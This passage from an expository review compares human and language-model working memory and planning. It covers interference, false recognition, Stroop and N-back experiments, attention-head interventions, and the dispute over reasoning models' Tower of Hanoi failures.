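When people recall a list straight after reading it, they tend to do best on the last few items, while most of the models Chattaraj and Raj tested did worst on the most recent value. Chattaraj and Raj also make a broader claim, that the models' pattern is the opposite of the human one, because new material usually disrupts people's memory of old material more than the reverse. That claim is less secure. They tested no people, and their longest condition had 13,800 updates, too many for a person to sit through. They also acknowledge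 that the human balance depends on how similar the items are, how well people learned the first ones and how long they wait before recalling them. Benton Underwood's 1957 review, which they cite for the human pattern, is best known for evidence that old material disrupts memory of new material, an effect called proactive interference. It showed that people who had already learned many lists in the laboratory forgot most of a new list within a day.

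A few updates cause trouble only when there are many categories. In one of Wang and colleagues' tasks, named people move from city to city and the participant has to say where someone now lives. This task had far fewer updates, and the models did almost perfectly.

### Recognising words that were not there

People also remember things that were never there. Those who study the words "bed", "rest", "awake" and "dream" often say later that "sleep" was on the list. Hou and colleagues found that people accepted 77% of such related words, while the language models they tested accepted 45%.

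These figures make models look less prone to false memories than they are, because many of the weaker models could barely tell studied words from new ones of any kind. A more useful measure is how much more often a participant accepts a related word than an unrelated one. This difference was 46 percentage points for people and 16 for all the models together. Among the 21 models that could reliably tell studied words from unrelated ones, it was within 6 points of the human figure, a gap small enough to be chance. A warning about the trick reduced false recognition by about 5 points in both people and models. Cao, Schooler and Zafarani reported in 2025 that language models can make human-like recognition errors of this kind even when their recall is nearly perfect.

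Another of Hou and colleagues' tests makes it hard to attribute such errors to lost information. Participants were given a list of 16 words five times and tried to recall it after each round. People recalled 7.2 words after the first round and about 1.5 more after each further round. The models recalled 13.5 after the first round and did not improve. When later asked which words had been on the list, the models wrongly accepted 28% of the new words, compared with 4% for people. The list was still in the models' input, whereas people no longer had it, so the two kinds of false recognition may have different causes.

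### Ignoring a distraction

Working memory also involves keeping an instruction in mind when something else prompts a different response. The standard test is the Stroop task, in which participants see colour words printed in coloured ink and name the ink colour. If "blue" is printed in red, the correct answer is "red". People respond more slowly when the word and ink disagree, because reading is automatic, but they remain accurate over long lists.

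Patel and colleagues (preprint March 2025; *PNAS Nexus* 2026) showed GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet images containing between one and forty words. With five colour words printed in mismatched colours, GPT-4o named 91% of the colours correctly. With longer lists, it increasingly read out the words instead. The journal's press release, *AI fails classic attention test*, gives its accuracy as 57% for ten words and 15% for forty, while Dolan's *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test* (2026) gives 1% for both twenty and forty. Both accounts describe a collapse, but they also disagree on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy with forty words, which is 24% in one and 10% in the other.

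The words themselves caused the collapse. Both models named the colours of meaningless strings of Xs almost perfectly, which rules out the length of the list and poor colour vision as causes. In one conversation, Claude 3.5 Sonnet received an image of ten mismatched words without any instructions. It correctly identified the Stroop test but got three of the ten colours wrong.

According to PNAS Nexus, the 2024 models GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had similar results to the 2025 models GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5. Patel told Dolan that some models write a short program to find the colours and then tend to solve the task perfectly. He doesn't count this as passing, just as he wouldn't count a person who blurs their vision to avoid reading. That is reasonable for studying attention inside the model, but the program counts as part of the system if the purpose is to find out what the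 system can do. Patel says, "We are not claiming that LLMs cannot do this task".

In a text version of the task, where a written label replaces the ink, Hou and colleagues found that conflict between the word and the label lowered the models' accuracy from 93% to 56% and people's from 98% to 93%. But the accuracy of the nine largest models fell only about 4 points more than people's, and this difference could be due to chance. Large models seem able to ignore the word when the items are short pieces of text, but not when they are long lists in images.

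De Langis and colleagues found the same weakness in a test where the participant responds to the middle letter of a string such as B B C B B. When the surrounding letters called for a different response, the models they tested were right 40–60% of the time, compared with about 95% for people. Reasoning did help here, raising one small Llama model from 47% to 91%, but the model used hundreds of tokens on a question that people answer in under half a second.

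The six models also took the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task. The participant matches each card to one of four others by colour, shape or number, without being told which rule applies. After each card the experimenter says only "right" or "wrong", and occasionally changes the rule without warning. Healthy adults get about 77% right. Five of the six models got between 30% and 32%, and the sixth got 12%. Picking one of the three rules at random for every card would give a score of about 33%.

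Advice to keep the rule after "right" and change it after "wrong" raised the best score to 50%, and putting the advice under headings raised it to 52%. Among the reasoning models, Qwen3-8B from 2025 reached 53% with the advice, while a reasoning version of Llama 3.1 8B never got above 30%. People's most common error on this task is to keep using the old rule after it has changed. The models rarely made this error because they had seldom settled on a rule.

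A small memory can't explain this failure, because a participant who follows the advice needs to remember only the last card and the feedback on it. The models' accuracy also declined as the conversation went on, as one would expect if earlier cards interfered with the current one, although a long conversation may reduce accuracy in other ways too.

### Which limits people and models share

People, monkeys and crows can keep track of only a handful of items that they can no longer see. Language models don't have this limit when they only need to store items, unless a developer builds it in.

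The best candidate for a limit shared by people and models is difficulty in using the right item when similar ones compete with it. Their wrong answers are often of the same kind, such as an outdated value or a related word. But the difficulty starts at very different points. A person following changes in 46 categories would lose track almost at once, whereas the average model still gave the latest value correctly 85% of the time after three changes to each. People and models also both tend to fall into automatic responses, but people can resist this over forty words, while several leading models of 2025 could not.

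In two cases, the order of difficulty for language models is the reverse of that for people. Most models recall the newest of many competing values less accurately than the oldest, while people tested immediately usually recall the newest more accurately. Small models can repeat nine digits more reliably than people but are worse than people at reversing three. Both differences shrink or disappear in some larger or newer models, so they are a poor basis for general claims about artificial systems.

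This evidence supports the weaker version of step 4 in the argument from shared limits, namely that adding similar items makes a task harder for both people and models. It does not support the claim that they should fail at the same points. When a model fails on these tests, the right answer is usually still in its input, so the fault must lie in how the model selects or uses that input.

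## What happens inside a language model when it makes a human-like memory error

Researchers can record every number a language model computes and change some of them to see what happens, which nobody can do with a person. This lets them look directly for the source of the model's memory errors. Much of this work uses the N-back task, which Wayne Kirchner introduced in 1958 to study memory in people.

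### The N-back task and its lures

In the N-back task, which extends the 2-back task to other distances, the participant says whether each letter matches the one N places back. In the 2-back version, the last letter of t, d, m, d is a match because the letter two places back is also d. *Does Extreme Language Control Training Improve Cognitive Control?* gives this example and two harder ones that end in a lure, a letter repeated at the wrong distance. The correct answer is "no match" for both d, h, m, d, where the last letter repeats the one three places back, and t, h, d, d, where it repeats the one just before it.

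People are slower and less accurate on lures than on other non-matches. *The Relationship of Anxiety and Stress With Working Memory Performance* explains that lures are included because, without them, a participant could do well by answering "match" whenever a letter seemed familiar. Someone who accepts a lure has remembered the letter but confused its position.

The percentage of correct answers is a poor measure of performance on this task. Many versions have 8 matches among 24 letters, so a participant who ignored the letters and answered "match" at random one time in ten would be right 63% of the time. Researchers therefore compare the hit rate, which is the share of matches that the participant calls matches, with the false-alarm rate, which is the share of non-matches that the participant calls matches. *Sensitivity*, written $d'$, is

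$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate}),$$

where $z(p)$ is the point on a standard normal curve with a proportion $p$ of the area below it. For example, $z(0.5)$ is 0 and $z(0.84)$ is about 1. The random participant has a hit rate and a false-alarm rate of 10%, so $d'$ is 0.

Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, gave the task to Pythia-1.4b, a small open language model. On 2-back it recognised 88% of the matches and wrongly accepted 15% of the non-matches, so

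$$d' = z(0.88) - z(0.15) = 1.17 + 1.04 = 2.21.$$

On 3-back its $d'$ fell to 1.36, and on 4-back to 0.99.

### ChatGPT's apparent limit of three

The first comparison with people seemed to support the argument from shared limits. In *Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT*, Gong, Wan and Wang (2023) tested GPT-3.5 on 50 sequences of 24 letters at each level from 1-back to 3-back. Its performance fell at each level, reaching a $d'$ of about 1 on 3-back. They had chosen a $d'$ of 1 as the mark of a model's capacity limit, so they put GPT-3.5's capacity at about three. They called this limit "strikingly similar" to that of people, whose performance also drops markedly at 3-back.

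The decline remained when Gong and colleagues told the model after each letter whether it had been right, and when they asked it to explain its answers. Adding meaningless symbols next to the letters made the model do worse. In another version, the model had to remember the position of an X in a grid, and it did better with larger grids. Gong and colleagues suggested that positions in a larger grid may interfere with one another less. They concluded that the limit might come from the model's architecture, and that its memory might work somewhat like human memory at a low level.

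However, the capacity of three depends on the chosen threshold, and the human figures came from an earlier experiment by other researchers. GPT-4 did far better than GPT-3.5, but it was not tested beyond 3-back because it was expensive to run, so its failure point remained unknown.

Hu and Lewis (2024), in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, asked whether GPT-3.5 had been doing the right task. They used the same letter sequences but had each model name the letter it was comparing, in answers such as "a and k are different". If a model names the wrong letter, that letter shows which rule it is following.

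All eight models Hu and Lewis tested were perfect on 1-back. On 2-back, the weakest, Qwen 1.5 14B, named the right letter only 9% of the time. It nearly always named the letter one place back, as if the instructions had been for 1-back. It couldn't give two correct answers in a row even after ten short practice sequences with immediate feedback. Hu and Lewis point out that if a person made such systematic errors, psychologists would conclude that the person had misunderstood the instructions.

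GPT-3.5 was in the middle, with 51% on 2-back and 43% on 3-back. Models at this level tended to start with the right rule and drift towards an easier one. To find out why, Hu and Lewis changed the earlier answers in the input of one of these models, Gemma 2 27B. The more 1-back answers they put there, the more often the model later gave 1-back answers. The low average that seemed to show a small memory capacity was therefore at least partly due to early errors that led to more errors.

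The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, gave the right letter 99% of the time on 2-back and 93% on 3-back. On 10-back, which is far beyond the level at which people begin to struggle, it was right 57% of the time, and 72% when it was first given worked examples of all the easier levels.

But naming the letter makes the task easier. Once a model has written "a and k", it only has to compare two adjacent letters, which the models almost always did correctly. In the original task, the model has to find the earlier letter and compare it with the current one without writing anything down. Hu and Lewis showed that a strong model can find the right letter, but not whether it can also use that letter without writing it down.

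### Imprecise attention as an explanation

Gong and Zhang (2024), in *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models*, thought the difficulty lay in finding the letter. A model computes its attention weights from scores, one for each position, and makes each weight proportional to $e^{\text{score}}$. If the right position scores $\Delta$ higher than each of $K$ others, its weight is

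$$\frac{1}{1 + K e^{-\Delta}}.$$

If the right letter's attention score is 3 higher than each competitor's, it gets 80% of the attention weight with five competitors and 47% with 23. With many competitors, attention may therefore be spread too thinly to pick out the right letter, even though it has the highest score.

Gong and Zhang trained very small transformers on nothing but the N-back task. Their main design had a single layer with one attention head, which is one attention operation. (Large models have many heads in each layer.) They trained 50 such networks for each N. During training, the attention weights gradually gathered on the letter N places back, and accuracy rose as they did so. But networks trained on a larger N ended up with more widely spread weights and made more errors. To measure the spread, Gong and Zhang used entropy,

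$$-\sum_{i=1}^{24} \sum_{j \le i} w_{ij} \log w_{ij},$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the weight that letter $i$ gives to letter $j$. A letter that puts all its weight in one place adds 0 to this sum, and one that divides its weight equally among four places adds about 1.39.

The evidence for this explanation is a correlation. Entropy rose and accuracy fell as N increased, but something else could have caused either change. Most of the networks with a second layer or more heads scored above 95% from 1-back to 3-back, with only slight declines. Gong and Zhang caution against comparing their simplified networks directly with large language models.

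### Interference between letters

Xiong and colleagues (2026) found, in *Human-like Working Memory Interference in Large Language Models*, that a transformer with only two layers can learn to solve working-memory tasks perfectly, but a varied set of much larger language models, trained on ordinary text, fail them. The large models' errors resemble those that interference causes in people. These models did worse as memory load increased, and their answers were biased towards recent items and by regularities in the material.

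Xiong and colleagues then found that the models represented several items in a mixed form rather than simply copying the relevant one from their input. To answer correctly, the models had to suppress the irrelevant items. Performance improved when the researchers suppressed some of the information about the items' content, which suggests that the mixing contributes to the errors.

Xiong and colleagues also report that models with better working memory do better on standard benchmarks, and compare this with the link between working memory and general intelligence in people. De Langis and colleagues found no such link with attentional control or rule-switching in their six models. The results may differ partly because the two teams measured different things. Even in people, N-back scores often correlate only weakly with scores on complex span tasks such as the operation span, according to *A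 Latent Factor Analysis of Working Memory Measures Using Large-Scale Data*, although studies that combine several tests find a closer relation.

A correlation across models is also harder to interpret than one across people. Language models differ widely in size and training, and a large, well-trained model tends to do better on almost any test, so its memory may have nothing to do with its success on the other tests. To rule this out, researchers would need to compare models of similar size and training, or improve one model's memory and see whether its other scores rise.

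### Two explanations tested inside 15 models

Suppose a model doing 2-back reads r, t, k, r. It should compare the last r with t, two places back, and answer "no match", but it answers "match" because of the first r. In the *precision* account, the model's attention goes to the first r by mistake, so it reads the wrong letter. In the *interference* account, the model locates t, but information about the first r also affects its decision. Similarly, someone who copies a phone number incorrectly from a list may have read the wrong line, or may have read the right line and mixed in digits from the number they copied before, and the wrong number alone doesn't show which happened.

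Gong, a co-author of both the ChatGPT paper and the paper on imprecise attention, compared the two accounts in 15 language models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, with between 70 million and 14 billion parameters. Each model saw an instruction, three solved sequences and then the test sequence, in which the answers to earlier letters were always correct. This prevented errors from accumulating, as Hu and Lewis had found they did. The median $d'$ fell from 2.57 on 1-back to 0.91 on 4-back. On 2-back, the typical model accepted 79% of the lures that were one place off as matches, but only 4% of other non-matches.

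Gong looked for the attention heads that matter for the task by running each model on pairs of sequences that differed only in the target, the letter N places back, so that the right answer changed from "match" to "no match". He then copied one head's output from one run into the other. If this alone moved the model's answer most of the way toward its answer in the run the output came from, the head was important. On 2-back, the most important head accounted for 16% to 73% of the difference, depending on the model.

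When most of the models missed a true match, their attention was usually on the right position, whereas the precision account implies that it should have been on the wrong one. In the median model, the five most important heads gave a neighbouring position more weight than the target on only 16% of misses on 2-back and 7% on 3-back. On the other misses, the heads gave the target the most weight, and the error arose later. Sometimes the heads' output already favoured the wrong answer, and sometimes it favoured the right answer but later layers did not preserve it.

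The results for lures look different. In 91–96% of the cases where a model wrongly accepted a lure, the model attended more to a neighbouring position, usually the lure's, than to the target. These errors most resemble human ones, and at first sight they fit the precision account well.

Gong argues that the model's error is failing to use the lure's distance, and that attending to the lure is not itself wrong. The attention heads attend to earlier copies of the current letter wherever they occur. On a true match the copy is at the target, and on a lure trial it is at the lure. Even when the models correctly answered "no match", the heads favoured the target only about 25% of the time. The argument works only if the model has information about the distance.

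To check this, Gong trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal numbers as input, to tell matches from lures using only the vector the model had computed for the current letter. Gong measured how often the probe and the model each gave a randomly chosen match a higher score than a randomly chosen lure. Guessing would give 50%. On 2-back, the model's own preference for "match" was right 63% of the time in the median case, and the probe was right almost 100% of the time. The probe also identified 95% of the lures that the model had wrongly accepted.

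So the probe shows that the information was available in a simple form, but the models made little use of it. The probe can't show why their answers didn't depend on it, and as Gong acknowledges, what a probe can read from a model need not affect the model's behaviour.

### Removing letters and sharpening attention

Gong therefore also changed the models' internal numbers while they did the task. To sharpen attention, he multiplied the scores in the three most important heads by 1.5 before converting them into weights. If two letters have scores of 2 and 1, their weights are 73% and 27%, and sharpening changes these to 82% and 18%. To reduce interference, he identified the part of a vector that encodes a letter's identity and halved that part for every earlier letter except the target. The vectors still indicated that a letter had been there, but less clearly which one.

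| Change to the model | Median change in $d'$ |
|---|---|
| Removing half of the identity of all letters except the target | +0.60 |
| Removing all of it | +0.46 |
| Sharpening the three most important heads | +0.05 |
| Removing an equal amount of unrelated information | −0.03 |
| Removing the identity of the target instead | −1.54 |
| Switching off the ten most important heads | −0.93 |
| Switching off ten random heads | 0.00 |

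Reducing the other letters' identity raised $d'$ in 42 of 43 combinations of model and level, mainly by preventing false alarms. In Pythia-1.4b on 2-back, the false-alarm rate fell from 15% to 3% and the hit rate rose from 88% to 90%, which raised $d'$ from 2.21 to 3.16.

Gong explains the difference between the two changes with a simple formula. Let $S$ be the strength of the correct signal, $B$ the push that lures give towards "match", $D$ the variation that other letters add to the decision and $R$ the variation from everything else. If one removes a fraction $\alpha$ of the other letters' identity, then

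$$d' = \frac{S - (1-\alpha)B}{\sqrt{(1-\alpha)^2 D^2 + R^2}}.$$

For example, with $S = 2$, $B = 0.5$, $D = 1$ and $R = 0.5$, removing half raises $d'$ from 1.34 to 2.47. Sharpening one head affects only the small amount of unwanted information it passes on, whereas many heads in many layers contribute to $B$ and $D$. The formula also implies that removing everything should work best, giving a $d'$ of 4 in this example. In the real models, removing everything helped less than removing half, and Gong says the formula doesn't explain this.

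The contrast between 0.60 and 0.05 is less decisive than it looks. The experimenter has to know which letter is the target to remove the identity of all the others, and so does part of the model's work. Once the other letters are blurred, a clear repetition is nearly always a true match. Even a model that couldn't locate the target would benefit, because a lure would mislead it less, so the precision account also predicts an improvement. Sharpening strengthens whatever preference attention already has, so if the lure has the highest score, sharpening gives it even more weight.

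Gong treats the removal only as a test of what causes the errors, and it is good evidence that the identity of other letters causes them. The misses and the probe are stronger evidence that the errors arise after the models have found the target. Forcing the heads to attend to the target on lure trials, while leaving all the letters intact, would test the precision account more directly, but Gong did not make this change to the 15 models.

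### How far the finding extends

The evidence that attention finds the target is much weaker in the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, whose important heads attended elsewhere on 68% of misses on 2-back and 51% on 3-back. This may be because larger models divide the task among more heads, so the five Gong examined show only part of how the model does it. Switching off the top ten heads lowered $d'$ by about 1.6 in the smallest Pythia models but by only 0.21 in Qwen2.5-14B. Reducing the information about the other letters' identity still raised this model's $d'$ on 3-back from 1.60 to 3.38, so the evidence for interference holds up at this size.

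Leading models in 2026 are more capable than any of the 15, and many can write out intermediate steps, which Gong's test didn't allow. Some results suggest that interference also affects much larger models. *Unable to Forget* (2025) reports that in models with 0.6 billion to over 600 billion parameters, accuracy on a retrieval task fell in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of interference from earlier items, with no sign of levelling off. But those experiments measured only the models' answers, so they can't show whether the larger models fail at the same stage as Gong's.

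Different kinds of interference may not arise in the same way. In the test with repeatedly updated values, after at least 200 updates per category, models tended to get either more than 85% or less than 5% of the latest values right. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* suggests that attention has to select either the earliest or the latest value. If so, the models fail that test because they attend to the wrong entry, much as in the precision account. The paper also found only a weak correlation (0.21) between models' resistance to interference from old values and from new ones, which is evidence against a single memory limit behind both.

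Gong's study is a preprint from October 2026, so other researchers have had little time to check it. It uses one task with artificial letter sequences, and Gong collected no new data from people.

### Why the architecture does not force the limit

Gong also went back to the one-layer networks and found that imprecise attention doesn't fully explain their errors either. Suppose such a network always gives the same fixed weights to the current letter $x$ and the target $y$. Its answer then depends on a sum $u(x) + v(y)$, with one number for each letter. To detect matches, the sum would have to be high for b with b and for k with k, and low for b with k and for k with b. But

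$$[u(b) + v(b)] + [u(k) + v(k)] = [u(b) + v(k)] + [u(k) + v(b)],$$

so the two matches together always get the same total as the two non-matches. However precisely the network locates the target, it can't tell whether the letters are equal unless its attention weights themselves change when they are. When Gong fixed the attention of trained one-layer networks on exactly the two relevant letters, their $d'$ fell to about zero. How sharply a network distinguished neighbouring positions also had no relation to how well it did.

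A second layer solves the problem. The first layer can copy the target into the vector of the current letter, and the second can compare the two. One-layer networks fell from a $d'$ of 2.67 on 1-back to 2.15 on 6-back, while two-layer networks with learned position information scored between 6.4 and 7.2 at every level. The 15 language models have 6 to 48 layers, more than enough for this solution, but they don't use it reliably.

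These small networks learned only from artificial letter sequences. The one-layer networks still got worse as N increased, so a network can show a human-like decline without imitating human writing. Because the two-layer networks didn't get worse, the decline in deeper models must have something to do with their training.

The language models may show interference because they picked up human habits from text, but a simpler possibility is that they lacked practice. The two-layer networks had practised the N-back task on a very large number of sequences, whereas the language models had seen three solved examples. The student S.F. also needed long practice to extend his digit span. Training an ordinary language model on the N-back task would show whether practice removes the interference.

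Some networks without standard attention also have this weakness. Gong trained several that instead update a fixed-size memory at each letter. One of them, a selective state-space model, declined from a $d'$ of 8.2 on 1-back to 2.9 on 6-back. Another, a long short-term memory network (LSTM), solved every level with a memory of the same size. The LSTM declined too when its memory was made much smaller, and this is closer to what people ordinarily mean by limited storage.

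### What kind of match this is

Psychologists disagree about why human working memory is limited. Some think memories fade within seconds unless people rehearse them, and others think there are only a few places to store them. According to interference accounts, such as the one Klaus Oberauer and colleagues proposed in 2012, the items are still available but compete when a person tries to use one of them. Lures are good evidence for competition, since people who accept a lure haven't forgotten the letter. Hartshorne (2008), in *Visual working memory capacity and proactive interference*, notes that earlier items disrupt visual memory as well as memory for words and letters.

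Gong sees the models' limit as similar to the one in these accounts, and so do Xiong and colleagues. They are right at a general level, because in both people and models a wrong answer can come from an item that is still available and competes with the right one at the moment of use. The similarity is in how the errors arise, not only in the scores.

But the similarity is very abstract. Gong and Zhang based their idea that attention was too widely spread on Randall Engle's theory of executive attention, which explains people's limited working memory by their limited ability to control attention despite interference. Two years later, Gong cited the same theory among the accounts that his results resemble, although he had rejected imprecise attention as the explanation for large models. If a human theory can fit two opposing accounts of a model, the fit is weak evidence about the model's process.

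According to *Language and Memory Improvements following tDCS of Left Lateral Prefrontal Cortex*, lures engage left frontal brain regions involved in executive control, so people may have a separate process for resolving the conflict that lures create. Transformers don't explicitly implement such a process. People can also lose a letter altogether, which a model with the whole sequence in its input can't.

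As Gong points out, people's answers alone don't show whether they retrieved the wrong item or misused the right one. There is therefore no human finding to compare with the finding that the models' errors occur after the search for the target. Researchers could still give people and models the same sequences and test whether they accept the same lures, and whether making the letters easier to tell apart helps both.

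It matters more for the argument from shared limits that the models' limit isn't fixed. The argument's first premise is true of these 15 models, which have a working-memory limit on this task even though they have lost none of the letters. But a much smaller transformer can learn to do without the limit, so the point at which one model fails is a poor guide to what artificial systems in general can do.

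## Where planning breaks down in people and in machines

The argument's second premise is that people, other animals and artificial systems can all plan only so far ahead. Much of the recent dispute about planning in language models concerns one puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi. Psychologists have used it for decades to study how people solve problems. In 2025, researchers at Apple reported that leading models suddenly failed at it once it had more than a few discs.

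### The puzzle and its arithmetic

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of discs of different sizes, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the whole stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The original version had eight discs, according to Freiberger's *The Tower of Hanoi* (2012).

Before the largest disc can move, all the others have to be on the spare peg. The player then moves the largest disc once and brings the others back on top of it. So if $M(n)$ is the smallest number of moves that solves the puzzle with $n$ discs,

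$$M(n) = 2M(n-1) + 1,$$

and since one disc takes one move, $M(n) = 2^n - 1$. Three discs take 7 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023. Each extra disc roughly doubles the work, but the plan stays the same, and a player who knows how to move seven discs also knows how to move eight.

A solver with a perfect plan that makes occasional slips will still fail once the puzzle is large enough. If a single wrong move ruins the puzzle, and the solver gets each move right with probability $p$, independently of the others, its chance of finishing is $p^{2^n-1}$, as calculated earlier.

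| Discs | Moves | 99% accuracy per move | 99.9% accuracy per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | less than 0.01% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | practically 0% | 2% |

Plotted against the number of discs, either solver's success would appear to collapse, even though the solver is as accurate on its thousandth move as on its first. Any imperfect solver would show this collapse, so it doesn't by itself reveal a limit on planning. The calculation does assume that the solver never notices and corrects its mistakes, whereas people often do.

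### How people plan

Fansher, Shah and Hélie (2022), in *The effect of mode of presentation on Tower of Hanoi problem solving*, tested students who didn't know the puzzle. Each student had 15 minutes to solve it with four discs and another 15 with five. Some moved the discs on a computer screen. Others saw only a picture of the starting position and imagined the discs moving while they told an experimenter their moves. All the students who used the screen solved the puzzle with four discs, and 93% solved it with five. Of those who imagined the moves, 91% solved it with four discs and 63% with five.

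The students who worked in their heads seem to have planned more. On four discs they took about 14 seconds between moves, compared with 8 on the screen, and those who finished five discs needed fewer moves. They also reported less trial and error. The screen showed only where the discs were, so the extra failures without it probably came from losing track of them. Fansher and colleagues found the same broad pattern in a larger online experiment.

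When 37 adults solved a four-disc version of this puzzle, most of their errors came on moves 1, 5 and 9. Each of these moves starts the transfer of a smaller stack of two or three discs. The smallest disc can go to either of two pegs, and the right one depends on whether the stack has an odd or even number of discs. A player who doesn't look ahead to the end of the transfer can easily choose the wrong peg. The best performers paused especially long before these moves.

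Board games allow a more direct estimate of how far ahead people look. Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) fitted a computer model to people's moves in a version of four-in-a-row and found that stronger players planned further ahead, and that players planned less deeply when they had less time (*Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*). *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* uses those results to model experienced players as looking about five moves ahead, and argues that newcomers to a game rely on quicker and shallower simulation.

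People also adjust how far ahead they look. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, participants traced a path on a phone to collect gems without crossing the same point twice. Always going to the nearest gem solved some puzzles but led to a dead end in others, which required planning up to eight gems ahead. People tended to start with the shallowest plan that would work. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* finds that players think longer about positions where extra thought is more valuable. Expert players are believed to examine far fewer positions than chess programs do.

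They manage this partly by leaving things out. In the account of Ho and Abel (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, a person first builds a simplified version $c$ of the task and then makes a plan $\pi_c$ within it. The best simplification is the one that maximises

$$U(\pi_c) - C(c),$$

where $U(\pi_c)$ is how well the plan works in the full task and $C(c)$ is the cost of the things the person has to keep in mind. Someone crossing a room full of furniture might consider the table in the way and ignore the chairs by the wall.

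*"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (Chen, Cheyette and colleagues, 2026) suggests that people don't need to know what to leave out before they have made a plan. In its model, a person starts simulating at once, looks where the simulation is heading, and adds an object only when it is about to matter. The model makes good predictions while keeping track of only a few objects.

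In the Tower of Hanoi, a player can simplify by treating all the discs above the largest as one stack. This makes the plan easy to state, but the player still has to carry it out disc by disc. The puzzle therefore tests both planning and accurate execution, and a score alone doesn't separate them. (Experiments on planning in ravens and apes avoid long sequences like these, so they don't supply a comparable failure point.)

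### Apple's puzzle experiments

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025) tested several of that year's reasoning models on four puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi. In response, Barenholtz suggested that models imitate the limits of human writing. The models are now out of date, but the experiments still influence arguments about machine planning.

The other three puzzles were:

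- **Checker Jumping.** The player swaps two rows of coloured pieces along a line by sliding them and jumping over pieces of the other colour.
- **River Crossing.** Pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is there too.
- **Blocks World.** The player rearranges stacks of blocks into a given order.

Puzzles like these let researchers raise the difficulty in small steps without changing the rules. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size. It could write up to 64,000 tokens but could not run code. A simulator checked each move in its answers.

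Shojaee and colleagues compared reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same models. The ordinary versions did as well or better on easy puzzles, the reasoning models did better on moderately hard ones, and both solved none of the hardest. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight discs. They wrote more reasoning as the puzzles grew, but near the point where their accuracy collapsed they began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left.

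Two other results seemed to count against the idea that the models were planning. They did no better when the prompt included a correct algorithm and they only had to follow it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also solved the five-disc Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, almost every time, but failed a River Crossing puzzle that takes only 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that the model had seen fewer examples of River Crossing in its training text. They concluded that reasoning models had not developed general problem-solving abilities for planning tasks.

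### Output limits and impossible puzzles

Critics replied within days. One reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a short comment that credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing. Lawsen argued that the models had run into limits on the length of their answers. A move takes about ten tokens to write down, so a 64,000-token answer has room for the moves needed for twelve discs but not for thirteen.

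This can't explain failures at eight discs, where the full list of moves takes about 2,550 tokens, and Lawsen acknowledges that most models failed well before the limit. He attributes this to the models cutting their answers short. One model wrote that the pattern continued and that it would stop there to keep the answer from getting too long. Another critic reran the experiment and found that with nine or more discs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet stated that the task needed too many tokens, gave the correct algorithm, and then wrote a wrong list of moves without working through it. That would explain why the models wrote less reasoning on the largest puzzles.

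A limit on length doesn't explain the failures at seven and eight discs. In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues point out that with eight discs the first wrong move typically came at about move 40 of 255, long before any such limit. They also tested DeepSeek-R1 with the random choice of tokens switched off, in case unlucky choices had caused the failures. It then solved none of the eight-disc puzzles, compared with 18% when random choice was on.

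The River Crossing results had a more serious flaw. According to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a boat that holds $k$ people can carry $N$ pairs across only if $k$ is at least 4 or $N$ is at most $2k - 1$, so the puzzle is impossible with a three-person boat and six or more pairs. Shojaee and colleagues had included such puzzles and counted every answer as a failure. They have since removed these unsolvable puzzles, along with the Hanoi puzzles with more than twelve discs, and note that most models already failed River Crossing with three pairs.

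*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* also reports new tests in which reasoning models still had trouble with Tower of Hanoi puzzles of about eight discs, even when they could give their answer a few moves at a time. But the models solved River Crossing puzzles with more than 100 pairs when the boat was large enough, which is hard to reconcile with a general inability to plan around constraints.

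Lawsen found a smaller problem with Blocks World. The prompt asked for the shortest solution, while the simulator accepted any correct one. Finding a solution is easy, but finding the shortest can require a very long search, so the models may have been attempting a harder problem than the simulator required.

### Slips or failed plans

Even allowing for these objections, reasoning models of 2025 became unreliable at the Tower of Hanoi between seven and ten discs when they had to write out every move. *Lost in Context* (2026) reports the same for five such models, which solved 22% to 55% of puzzles with eight discs, 3% to 16% with ten, and at most 2% with twelve.

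One explanation is that the models can't plan that far ahead. Live Science's *'Not how you build a digital mind'* describes a 2026 review that attributes many reasoning failures to "an inability of holistic planning and in-depth thinking". On this view, a model writes plausible next moves without an overall plan, which matters more in longer puzzles.

In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) found the same collapse on a task that required no planning. They asked three reasoning models for the first moves of a ten-disc puzzle, varying the number of moves from a few to many, and gave them a rule for which disc to move. The rule is to write the number of the move in binary and find the position of its last 1. Move 12, for example, is 1100 in binary, and its last 1 is third from the right, so the third-smallest disc moves. They also labelled the discs in random order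 so that the models couldn't recite a memorised solution. Accuracy still fell sharply as the number of moves grew.

They attribute the collapse to small errors in attention. Only a few tokens matter at each step, but the model also gives some weight to irrelevant ones, and the resulting errors build up over a long text until one is large enough to produce a wrong token. Errors at different steps are correlated because they come from the same slightly wrong attention weights, so the formula $p^{2^n-1}$, which treats errors as independent, fits such data badly.

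In the simplest case of Raju and Netrapalli's own formula, the largest error in an answer has a normal distribution whose spread grows in proportion to the length $c$ of the task. The answer is right if that error stays below a threshold, so accuracy is

$$P\!\left(|Z| < \frac{k}{c}\right),$$

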